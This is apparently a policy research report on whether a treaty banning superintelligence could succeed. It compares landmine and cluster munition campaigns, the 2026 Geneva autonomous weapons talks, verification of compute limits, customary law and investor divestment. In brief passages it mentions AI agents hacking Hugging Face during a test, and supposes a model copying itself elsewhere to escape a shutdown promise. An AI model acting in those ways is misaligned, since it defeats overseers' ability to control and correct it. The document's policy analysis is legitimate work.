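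Each step of a race can also be tempting even when the race as a whole is not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game with many rounds. In each round, players earn 2 each if both cut corners on safety and 1 each if both are careful. If only one cuts corners, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. Cutting corners therefore always earns more in a given round. But it also builds up a risk of losing everything, and once that risk can exceed about 13 percent, two careful players do better over the whole game. (The resemblance to the threshold in the earlier example is a coincidence.) AI developers face a similar problem, because each new model brings in revenue soon, while the danger grows over many models and no single model seems to be the one that makes it too great.

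Roussel and his co-authors try to work out when each kind of game applies. In their model, two states choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If both governments think an uncontrolled superintelligence would be bad enough, both pause of their own accord. If they fear it less than they fear the other side winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. The trust dilemma lies between these two cases. In another case, the leader pauses but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

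Chinese companies are only months behind American ones, so the two countries are close to the conditions that favor racing in the model. The team concedes there seems to be little room for a pause now but thinks there will be more as fear of losing control spreads. Two of its members, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban.

### Belief about risk and the force of stigma

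In the worked example, each extra percentage point of perceived risk lowers the value of building by 5, as much as the entire stigma does. Persuading a government that the risk is 15 percent rather than 5 percent therefore has the same effect as multiplying the stigma by eleven. The numbers are invented, but whenever the stakes are very large, a small change in the odds matters more than any embarrassment other countries can cause.

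Convincing leaders in Washington and Beijing that superintelligence would endanger them also avoids some of the problems that weaken stigma. They need not accept anyone's moral authority, and they cannot easily win votes by defying a danger to themselves. The Red Cross used its study of landmines to try to change soldiers' beliefs in the same way. Such evidence cannot succeed against a weapon that really is useful, but people disagree about whether superintelligence would be useful at all.

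Each government has to believe in the danger and believe that the other does too. If Americans became convinced and the Chinese did not, the United States could pause while China caught up. Katzke and Futerman think that two governments that saw each other as rational would find it fairly easy to reach this mutual understanding. But governments have often misjudged each other's fears, and a leader who announces that AI is too dangerous to build may seem to a rival to be trying to slow the rival down.

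Most of the evidence that belief is changing is about people who do not make the decision. Roussel's team cites open letters from scientists and polls in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Almost the same share of Americans supported the nuclear ban treaty in the 2022 experiment, and their support has not led to the removal of any warheads.

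A treaty could directly affect beliefs about the danger of superintelligence, because governments that gave up their own right to build it would be showing that they took the danger seriously. The signal would be weak coming from states that could not have built it anyway.

### A few powerful developers

Many countries once made antipersonnel mines, and armed groups could improvise their own, but very few organizations can build frontier AI, and nearly all of them are in the United States or China. These organizations rely on even fewer suppliers, including the chip maker TSMC, its supplier ASML, and the American company Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips. Roussel and his co-authors give this concentration as their reason for modeling the race as a contest between two players.

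Concentration supports the third premise, that outsiders can recognize and discover the banned act. Campaigners can name the companies. Large projects are also hard to hide because they are so expensive. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. In the earlier example, certain detection would raise the expected stigma from 1.25 to the full 5.

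The same concentration weakens the second premise. The developers belong to the two states best able to ignore foreign disapproval, and the extra stigma makes little difference when the forgone value is 70. The mine ban could also succeed one country at a time. Each country that destroyed its stocks made some villages safer, even while Russia kept millions of mines. A superintelligence ban that persuaded China but not the United States would fail, because one state that builds superintelligence can undo the restraint of all the others.

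Having few developers makes a bargain between them simpler, since only two governments would have to trust each other. A treaty made without the United States and China would not have that advantage.

### What exactly would be banned

A landmine is an object, and its victims are visible. Superintelligence would be a level of ability that developers reach by doing more of what they already do, so a treaty banning it has to choose which part of that process to forbid.

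The simplest treaty would ban superintelligence itself. It would target what people fear, which matters for stigma, and would not restrict any other AI. But outsiders could not show that anyone had broken it until a superintelligence existed, when it would be too late, and until then every developer could claim that its latest model was not superintelligent.

A limit on computing power would apply earlier. Developers measure training in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. Four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above a set level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Common estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵, so the higher limits would have allowed it, while the lower ones would forbid models much weaker than those now on sale. This thousandfold range suggests that nobody knows how much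 computing superintelligence needs.

Any fixed computing limit would also become less protective as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore combines computing limits with restrictions on research towards superintelligence. Research done by AI may be the most important to restrict, since AI abilities could rise very rapidly if AI systems improve their successors. But coding agents are already central to AI engineering, so a treaty would have to distinguish a programmer using an AI assistant from an AI system designing its successor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check a research ban but deliberately leaves open which research the ban should cover.

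| What the treaty bans | What outsiders could check | What else it might stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | Almost nothing until it exists | Nothing | Proof comes too late |
| Training above a computing limit | Large data centers and chip sales | Ordinary models above the limit | Better algorithms need less computing |
| Automated AI research | Little without staff, whistleblowers or inspectors inside | Coding tools that developers use every day | No agreed boundary |

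Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who find that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses of a technology and when the technology is not integrated throughout a country's armed forces and economy. Otherwise, inspectors have to see so much that they learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need unusually large data centers and nobody would yet depend on its product.

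Katzke and Futerman made that argument in December 2024, and it looks weaker two years later. American forces now use commercial frontier models in war and must adopt new ones within a month. The company that trains the next model also supplies the military, and the model may be both a step towards superintelligence and the next version of a targeting tool. The United States would therefore have more to hide from inspectors than they assumed. They did suggest separating the computers that train frontier models from those that run military AI, which would help if both governments agreed to it.

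A treaty without the United States and China would have no inspectors in either country. Its members could track chip sales and photograph data centers from space, but the images would not show whether the computers inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A computing limit is therefore the only one of the three rules that non-developer states could partly check from outside. It is also the hardest to stigmatize. Campaigners would have to explain why using 10²⁵ operations is shameful when using 10²⁴ is not, and a company that exceeded the limit could truthfully say it was building a better coding assistant.

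## Whether a ban among non-developers could create a norm

A ban could restrain American or Chinese developers as a norm only if many governments first agreed on what is wrong and described it in the same way. Governments have been trying to do this for autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. These weapons are the closest precedent for superintelligence because in both cases people object to something software can do, and the states furthest ahead in developing it want to avoid restrictions.

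### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The CCW works by consensus, and Canada and Norway went outside it to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Its members last adopted a protocol on any weapon in 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold's reports on the talks are published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

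In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to write a new protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was about to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule that would finish in 2028. On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's members to begin negotiating "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

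The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from November 16. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. American delegates preferred voluntary standards. Russia's delegates said the laws of war already cover these weapons, and they blocked the agenda on the first day.

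China did not vote against the October resolution, but its position falls short of support. Since 2018 Chinese diplomats have said they favor banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. Their definition covers only weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once started and that learn in ways their makers do not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would hardly affect China's own programs. A government could likewise condemn superintelligence while defining it as something its companies are not building.

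Any member could block a decision in Geneva, so the majority spent the last two days offering weaker wording. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed.

| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
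| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. Any member can still refuse. AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, expects the group to sort out which weapons states can forbid under the laws of war and which they can only regulate. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, as quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

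In 2021, according to Human Rights Watch, the members told the same group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". They have since moved from elaborating measures to elaborating an instrument, which is a small step for five years of work. Governments' positions have also shifted somewhat. Britain opposed a binding protocol in 2021, alongside the United States, Russia and Israel, but it did not vote against the October resolution.

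Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly once roughly a third of states have adopted it. The 98 states are well over a third of the UN's members, yet no such cascade has reached the United States or Russia. The rule of thumb may still hold, because it applies to states that have adopted a norm, and these have only said they would negotiate one. But the case shows how long a large majority can hold a view without changing the conduct of the states that matter most.

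### Why landmine methods fit badly

Years before the Geneva conference, the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer doubted that campaigners against killer robots could repeat the success of the landmine campaign. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), they compared the two campaigns, along with those against cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and concluded that the killer robots campaign had copied the older strategy without adapting it to a different kind of problem.

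Unlike a landmine, which is an object that an army can remove from its stores, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to a drone, a missile or a ship, sometimes by changing only the software. A ban on "autonomous weapons" therefore has no obvious boundary, and an outsider who photographs a drone cannot tell whether it picks its own targets.

The landmine campaign also had pictures of victims. Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). But a picture of a wound would not show whether a soldier or a program chose the target.

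Rosert and Sauer saw another weakness in the argument that machines cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, because better machines might be able to. In 2022 Russia, India and the United States were already telling the CCW that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russian delegates added that machines do not panic. Rosert and Sauer preferred to argue that leaving the decision to kill to a machine violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They also thought that states should write down a duty to keep humans in control of force instead of banning a category of weapon.

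Superintelligence fits the landmine model even less well, because it would be a level of ability and has no victims yet. The main argument against it is that nobody knows how to control it, and that argument could lose its force after technical progress or a convincing claim of progress. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement allows for this in its conditions for lifting the prohibition. If a laboratory announced that it had solved the control problem, the stigma against superintelligence might fade just when the laboratory was ready to build it.

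Campaigners could follow Rosert and Sauer and argue that no company has the right to build something able to overrule everybody else, whether or not it is safe. New test results could not refute this argument. But it might persuade fewer people, because many people who fear extinction would welcome a superintelligence that cured diseases and followed instructions.

### Negotiating somewhere else

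The Geneva outcome has strengthened the case for moving negotiations on autonomous weapons out of the CCW, as states did for landmines. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2022. Løvold now draws the same conclusion, and Reuters reports that some former military officials think states should be ready to consider it.

The treaty Human Rights Watch has in mind would be a partial ban. It would prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and it would regulate the rest. The United States and Russia would almost certainly stay out. Human Rights Watch's best reply is that the CCW would at most produce weak voluntary commitments, so supporters would be giving up only the hope of a treaty that included the major powers.

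There may be enough votes to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. In 2016, 123 states voted to open negotiations on the nuclear ban, and 163 voted for the October resolution on autonomous weapons. Some of the 163 may have supported it only because it left the talks in the CCW, where the major military powers have a veto. Four years after Human Rights Watch advised leaving, the treaty's supporters are still there, probably because many want the countries that make these weapons in the room. Until they leave, autonomous weapons are evidence only of how reluctant governments are to start a stigma-based treaty, not of whether one on AI would work.

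A group that wanted to ban superintelligence would have the advantage of not already being tied to a consensus forum, so it could adopt majority voting from the start. It would still need governments willing to lead, as Canada did on landmines and Norway did on cluster munitions. Both countries have now taken positions on frontier AI.

### What governments have asked for

In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. On September 21 a UN-backed scientific panel warned that AI safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The same day Finland and Norway launched an appeal to other governments, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published.

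The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya also signed. No leader from the United States, China, Britain, France or Japan had signed at launch, though the text remained open for others to endorse.

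The leaders declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but their requests were milder. They asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passed certain levels of ability. That last idea comes closest to a limit, because somebody would have to define the levels. But the leaders asked only for a meeting when a company passes one, and did not say that the company should stop.

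The leaders of Estonia, Finland and Latvia signed the Call less than a year after their countries left the mine ban. They evidently think some technologies need international control. But they have also shown that they will leave a ban they believe weakens their defenses against Russia, and they could see a superintelligence ban the same way if Russia or China refused to join.

Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Mistral AI and Synthesia. Neither Google nor any Chinese company signed.

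The signatories agreed to work on common methods for evaluating frontier models and on faster incident reporting. Policy makers promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised ways to switch off any models they control, including during training and internal use. The document lists loss of control as a risk but also describes advanced AI as a driver of progress, and it does not commit anyone to refrain from building a system.

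Britain plans to take the subject to the G20, a group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's proposal for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact would be an attempt to include them from the start, but its text would probably have to be acceptable to them.

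Some legislators in Britain and Canada want to go further than their governments. A proposed British law, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, addresses superintelligence specifically, and Canadian lawmakers have issued a statement on the danger. Miotti counts more than 150 lawmakers across the two countries who want binding limits, but neither government has adopted their position. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). Canada's government has signed the Call and the Paris Declaration, neither of which contains a ban.

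### Human control, testing and prohibition

Requiring human control, requiring tests and prohibiting superintelligence would restrict a developer to very different degrees, but supporters of a ban sometimes cite documents of all three kinds as signs of growing support.

| Demand | What a developer would have to do | Who has made it | Would it stop a superintelligence project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Keep people able to oversee its systems and shut them down | Signatories of the Call; Burnham | Only if regulators decided that no superintelligence could meet the requirement |
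| Testing | Let outsiders examine its models, and report serious incidents | Signatories of the Call and of the Paris Declaration | Only if a failed test barred release or further training |
| Prohibition | Not build superintelligence | Signatories of the 2025 statement; some British and Canadian lawmakers | Yes, wherever a government enforced it |

A demand for control can turn into a ban if developers have to prove control first. In September, Anthony Aguirre proposed something close to this. He wants every country to license AI companies only if they guarantee, both before development and before release, that their systems are controllable and safe. If no company can guarantee this for a superintelligence, none would get a license to build one. This would shift the burden of proof onto developers, much as Price described landmine campaigners shifting it onto armies. Aguirre also wants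 a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors.

Developers can also meet the same demand through paperwork alone. In the Paris Declaration, they agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and consistent with existing practices, so each company can largely decide how much it has to change. OpenAI and Anthropic could sign without canceling any training runs. Human control is a popular norm partly because almost all AI developers already claim to follow it.

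A norm against superintelligence itself has much less official support. Even if all 20 countries behind the Call had endorsed a ban, they would be less than a third of the roughly 65 that Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb requires.

### What the law could add

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. States codified this old principle in 1969 in Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If Norway and Kenya banned superintelligence, an American company could keep developing it at home without the United States breaking international law.

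A treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it also becomes customary international law. Custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in 1969, when Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the North Sea bed with West Germany by a method set out in a 1958 treaty that West Germany had signed but not ratified. The judges refused to impose the method. They held that a new custom could form in a short time, but only if state practice was extensive and virtually uniform and included the practice of states whose interests were specially affected.

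The United States and China would surely count as specially affected by a ban on superintelligence, since their companies are the ones it would stop. Other countries could reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger their people just as much. That argument has moral force and might persuade some judges that these countries' views matter too. But American and Chinese practice would still matter, and a custom that excluded the only two countries trying to build superintelligence would hardly be general.

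Another problem with counting abstention as practice is that states may abstain for reasons other than a sense of duty. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, France argued that Turkey could not prosecute a French officer for a collision at sea, partly because states had rarely brought such prosecutions. The judges answered that this would prove a custom only if those states had held back out of a sense of duty. A country without a frontier developer abstains from building superintelligence because it lacks the means. Signing a treaty would show that it now accepted a duty, but the duty would not have changed its conduct.

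Nuclear weapons are the most discouraging precedent. By 1996 no state had used one in war for half a century, and the General Assembly had repeatedly condemned their use. The International Court of Justice still found no customary rule specifically prohibiting their use, because some powerful states still relied on deterrence. When the United States, Britain and France rejected the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, they also said they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law.

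Statements like that can keep a government from being bound even if a custom does form. A state that objects clearly while a rule is emerging, and keeps objecting, is exempt from it as what lawyers call a persistent objector. No state may opt out of a few very basic rules, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, but a ban on superintelligence is far from having that status. The United States could escape a customary ban by objecting early and often, which would require almost nothing of it.

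The members' domestic laws would be the most useful, because a country can regulate what foreign companies do on its territory. If Britain passed a ban, it could forbid Google DeepMind's staff in London from working towards superintelligence. The company could then move the project to California, though it would lose time and perhaps some staff unwilling to relocate.

### How a norm might reach the developers

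Without legal force over the developer states, a treaty would have to influence people there. One way would be to define superintelligence, which still has no agreed definition. If several dozen governments settled on a threshold, journalists, employees and members of Congress could ask whether a company's latest model had crossed it. A definition as narrow as China's for autonomous weapons would have the opposite effect, because every company could say that its models fell outside it.

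A treaty could also expose a gap between a company's promises and its conduct. Bower traced this kind of rhetorical entrapment in American landmine policy, and the Paris Declaration already contains some promises that critics could use in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to be able to shut their models down, even during training. If either openly began trying to build superintelligence, critics could ask for evidence that the shutdown would work on a system more capable than its operators. The company would have to produce the evidence, weaken its promise or delay. It could also reply that it promised only to shut down operations within its control, which would exclude a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

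Employees have used this kind of pressure before. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to design AI for weapons, a promise it dropped almost seven years later, in February 2025. The employees did not stop the program, however. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work, and Maven has since grown into the targeting system that American commanders used against Iran.

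Frontier AI researchers should have more leverage than Google's employees had in 2018, because far fewer companies could take over the work. If senior staff at two or three laboratories refused to work on superintelligence, they might delay it by months. A treaty could make refusal seem respectable rather than eccentric, and employees could cite it to colleagues who had never thought about the question. The treaty would have less effect in China, where employees and voters have little freedom to campaign against a national priority.

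In polls, voters in democracies are sympathetic to such treaties. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute in which 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. The institute campaigns for one, and the question did not mention what Britain might have to give up. Large majorities also told researchers that they supported the nuclear ban, but their governments did not join it.

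### Whose restraint would count

The judges' objection in the *Lotus* case also weakens the moral argument for a ban. Many countries that joined the mine ban gave up weapons they had, but a country that could not have built superintelligence gives up nothing comparable by renouncing it.

Some members could offer more. France has Mistral AI, Canada has Cohere, and Britain hosts much of DeepMind. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the Call, has huge data centers under construction. None of these countries is about to produce a superintelligence, but each could deny something useful to anyone who tries, and would give up some chance of catching up by joining. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, they are closer to being critical states than Iceland or Moldova. A treaty with ten such members might carry more weight than one with fifty that had nothing to lose. But these governments have worked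 hard to attract AI investment, so they would be the most difficult to recruit.

The treaty's rules would have to make clear that its members were giving something up. If France signed a ban with a threshold far above anything the French company Mistral could reach, it would sacrifice no more than a country with no AI industry. A threshold low enough to restrict French companies would show that France was serious, but French ministers would have to explain to the public why American companies could continue without the same limits.

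### The risk of defiance

Outside pressure can harden a government's position, as it did in Austria and Cuba. According to Aguirre, Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in a speech to the General Assembly on September 22, the day after leaders published the Call. The Call had asked for little more than testing, shared information and talks. Trump may have been stating a settled view instead of reacting to the Call, but an outright ban from the same governments would give him more to object to.

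Treaty members could lower this risk by leaving the public argument in the United States to Americans. A president would find it harder to dismiss Americans such as Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, who signed the 2025 statement, than European officials. If the treaty used the statement's wording, American campaigners could say that other countries had adopted their idea. The treaty would then support the norm rather than create it, and the norm would depend heavily on how strong the American campaign already was.

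Great powers can also suppress a norm without openly defying it. In Geneva, the United States and Russia steered concern about autonomous weapons towards voluntary standards and existing law, rather than arguing that machines should kill without restraint. The majority made repeated concessions to keep both countries in the talks. Excluding objectors from a superintelligence treaty would avoid such concessions, but Washington could still offer its own voluntary code and invite the treaty's members to sign it instead. Governments that wanted good relations with the United States would find the invitation hard to refuse.

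Even a treaty that avoided these problems might come too late. If willing governments opened negotiations in January 2027 and moved as fast as the landmine negotiators, their ban would enter into force in mid-2029. Campaigners who expect superintelligence sooner would have to put most of their effort into the negotiations. Draft definitions, public hearings and arguments with company scientists can begin changing minds in developer states before any government has signed.

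## Whether a ban could move investment away from frontier AI

A treaty that the American government ignored might still restrain American AI companies through their investors, but only if those companies ended up with less funding or paid noticeably more for it.

### How a weapons ban reaches investors

The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to assist anyone in producing the weapons. It does not mention investment, so each government has had to decide whether financing a manufacturer counts as assistance. Campaigners say it does, and in October 2009 they began pressing for national laws against such investment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Ban Investment in Cluster Munitions* (2009). The convention's members never made this a common rule. At their 2015 review conference they agreed only that states "may wish to consider" a law, according to the campaign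 Stop Explosive Investments (2018). By 2017 ten countries, roughly a tenth of the membership, had passed one: Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Samoa, Spain and Switzerland.

Many investors avoid certain companies even when no law requires it. A large pension fund or sovereign fund may publish a list of companies it will not own, which smaller funds can copy. A bank may stop lending to a manufacturer because it does not want its customers to read about the loan. To encourage such decisions, the Dutch peace organization PAX and a Belgian partner began in 2009 to name the institutions that financed cluster munitions producers and those that had stopped. PAX updated the list almost every year, according to its *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (2018).

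### Why Textron stopped making cluster bombs

Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, looks like the campaign's biggest success. PAX had found 49 financial institutions with nearly $12.5 billion invested in the company between June 2012 and April 2016. On August 30, 2016, Textron announced that it would stop making its cluster bomb, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

Abramson and Jensen's *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* reports that Textron, in a filing with the American stock market regulator, cited "reduced orders" and a political environment that made it hard to get government approval for foreign sales. The company did not mention its investors, and deliveries continued through 2017. Three months before the filing, the Obama administration had suspended transfers of the bomb to Saudi Arabia, whose coalition had used it in Yemen. ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker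 to stop production* reports that a Textron spokesman publicly defended the bomb as "a smart, reliable air-to-ground weapon" that complied with American policy and law.

Stigma probably contributed, because Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had documented the bomb's use in Yemen before Obama acted. But it seems to have affected Textron through a customer and an export license. The company also made aircraft and helicopters, so it could drop one declining product at little cost.

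### The money behind nuclear weapons

Textron now also appears on a campaign list of 25 companies that help make nuclear weapons, published in *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), the latest report of the Don't Bank on the Bomb project. Muñoz and Snyder found 301 financial institutions with significant ties to those companies, up from 260 in the previous count.

| Year of count | Shares and bonds held | Loans and underwriting |
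|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $461 billion | $286 billion |
| 2023 | $477 billion | $276 billion |
| 2024 | $514 billion | $270 billion |
| 2025 | $709 billion | $300 billion |

These totals cover each company's whole business, so they include money for Boeing's airliners. The jump in holdings in 2025 may largely reflect higher share prices rather than new purchases. Loans and underwriting, in which banks help a company sell new shares or bonds, are a better measure of new money. Even these have grown since 2022, though by only 5 percent.

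Campaigners can point to the growing number of institutions that restrict investment in nuclear weapon producers. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Moving Away from Mass Destruction* (2023) counted 109, up from 35 in 2014. Of these, 55 excluded the producers completely, while the other 54 had policies with loopholes. The 55 came from 15 countries, of which only Ireland and New Zealand belong to the nuclear ban treaty. The norm has therefore influenced investors whose governments reject it. However, some of these policies are older than the treaty, so it cannot have caused all of them.

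Policies have loosened since then. In a survey of fund managers reported in Bloomberg's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026), 38 percent barred nuclear weapon makers and 34 percent allowed them. Many had relaxed their rules on defense companies in recent years, as governments urged investors to help pay for rearmament.

Investors in the treaty's member countries also had very little money to withdraw. Of the 301 institutions, only three, all South African, came from a country that had joined. Ten investors, eight of them American, held two thirds of the shares and bonds. Investors in a superintelligence ban's member countries could have more to withdraw if the ban attracted countries with large pension funds, such as Canada or the Netherlands.

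### Why selling shares does so little

A fund that sells its shares only changes who owns them. The Future of Life Institute's *New report calls out banks that make nuclear weapons investments* (2019) describes this happening on a large scale in an earlier round of the nuclear count, in which 94 institutions with at least $55.5 billion invested had pulled out and 90 newcomers had put in $107.8 billion.

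Selling can still hurt a company indirectly. If enough investors sell, the share price has to fall to attract buyers. The company then gets less for any new shares it issues, which means it must offer a higher return on them. That return is part of its cost of capital, and as the cost of capital rises, fewer projects look profitable enough to start.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculate how large this effect is. The two finance professors compare a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some refuse to own certain companies. The refusal raises those companies' cost of capital, relative to other companies, by approximately

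*P* × *w* × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

*P* is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, and *w* is the targeted companies' share of the stock market. *γ* is the share of all investment capital whose owners refuse to hold the targeted companies' shares. If *γ* is 10 percent, the remaining investors have to hold about 11 percent more of those shares than before. The term *γ*/(1 − *γ*) is this increase.

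The last term depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the returns on targeted shares and on all others. If the two groups rise and fall together, *ρ* is close to 1 and the term is close to zero. An investor can then swap one group for the other with almost no change in risk, so needs hardly any discount. If targeted shares move independently of the others, holding more of them makes a portfolio riskier, so buyers demand a bigger discount.

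Using American data, Berk and van Binsbergen set *P* at 6 percent, *w* at 27 percent, *γ* at 2 percent and *ρ* at 0.93. The cost of capital then rises by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points, so a company that had to earn 10 percent on a project would now have to earn 10.0044 percent. They also try the highest estimate they found for socially conscious investors' share of all capital, 33 percent, and the increase is still only about a tenth of a percentage point. They conclude that the refusing investors would need more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

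They also checked how share prices changed when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible American firms. Prices rose by about a quarter of one percent when companies joined, too little to distinguish from chance.

Other economists have estimated larger effects. The model assumes that the remaining investors will readily buy more of anything that becomes slightly cheaper, but many large funds follow fixed rules and do not respond to small discounts. The true effect could be several times the estimate and still be small.

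### An example: Anthropic's share sale

Suppose a superintelligence ban persuaded the owners of 10 percent of all investment capital to refuse shares in frontier AI developers and the technology companies behind them. Assume that these companies make up 25 percent of the stock market and that their correlation with other shares is 0.7, because AI shares often move on news that affects nobody else. Keeping *P* at 6 percent, the increase in their cost of capital is

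0.06 × 0.25 × 0.10/0.90 × (1 − 0.49) = 0.00085

or 8.5 basis points. The assumptions are favorable to campaigners, who would be doing very well to win over a tenth of the world's capital.

| Case | *w* | *γ* | *ρ* | Increase in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berk and van Binsbergen's main estimate | 27% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Their highest share of refusing investors | 27% | 33% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
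| AI companies, a tenth of capital refuses | 25% | 10% | 0.70 | 8.5 |
| AI companies, half of capital refuses | 25% | 50% | 0.70 | 77 |

Anthropic's share sale raised about $81 billion at $83 a share. If its shareholders required a 10 percent return and expected dividends to grow by 5 percent a year forever, the share price would equal next year's dividend divided by the difference between those two rates. Constant dividend growth is a crude assumption for a company that does not yet make a profit. A required return of 10.085 percent would widen the difference from 5 to 5.085 percentage points and lower the price by 1.7 percent, to about $81.60. The same sale would then have raised $1.4 billion less.

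That would hardly have changed its plans. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, roughly thirty times the shortfall. The shares also rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, a price change ten times as large.

### How frontier AI raises money

The model describes investors trading existing shares, but AI companies are unusually dependent on new money. Anthropic's offering brought in about 9 percent of its $900 billion in spending commitments, and it will have to get the rest from customers, lenders and further share sales. It therefore cannot ignore its share price for years, as a mature company that pays for everything out of profits could.

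Borrowing is growing quickly too. The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the investor's chips. If one company in such a loop has trouble raising money, its suppliers and backers may suffer too.

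Investors who refused to lend during a panic could therefore do more damage than the formula suggests, because there might be no lenders to replace them. But this would happen only if the market was already in trouble, and the treaty's members could not choose the timing. Members might also hesitate to make a financial crisis worse, since their own pension funds would lose money.

Much of the money for frontier AI comes from companies that do not need outside investors. Google pays for its AI research largely out of advertising revenue, and Microsoft and Amazon earn large profits from cloud computing. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If pension funds stopped financing the specialist laboratories, these companies could supply more of the money and gain more control.

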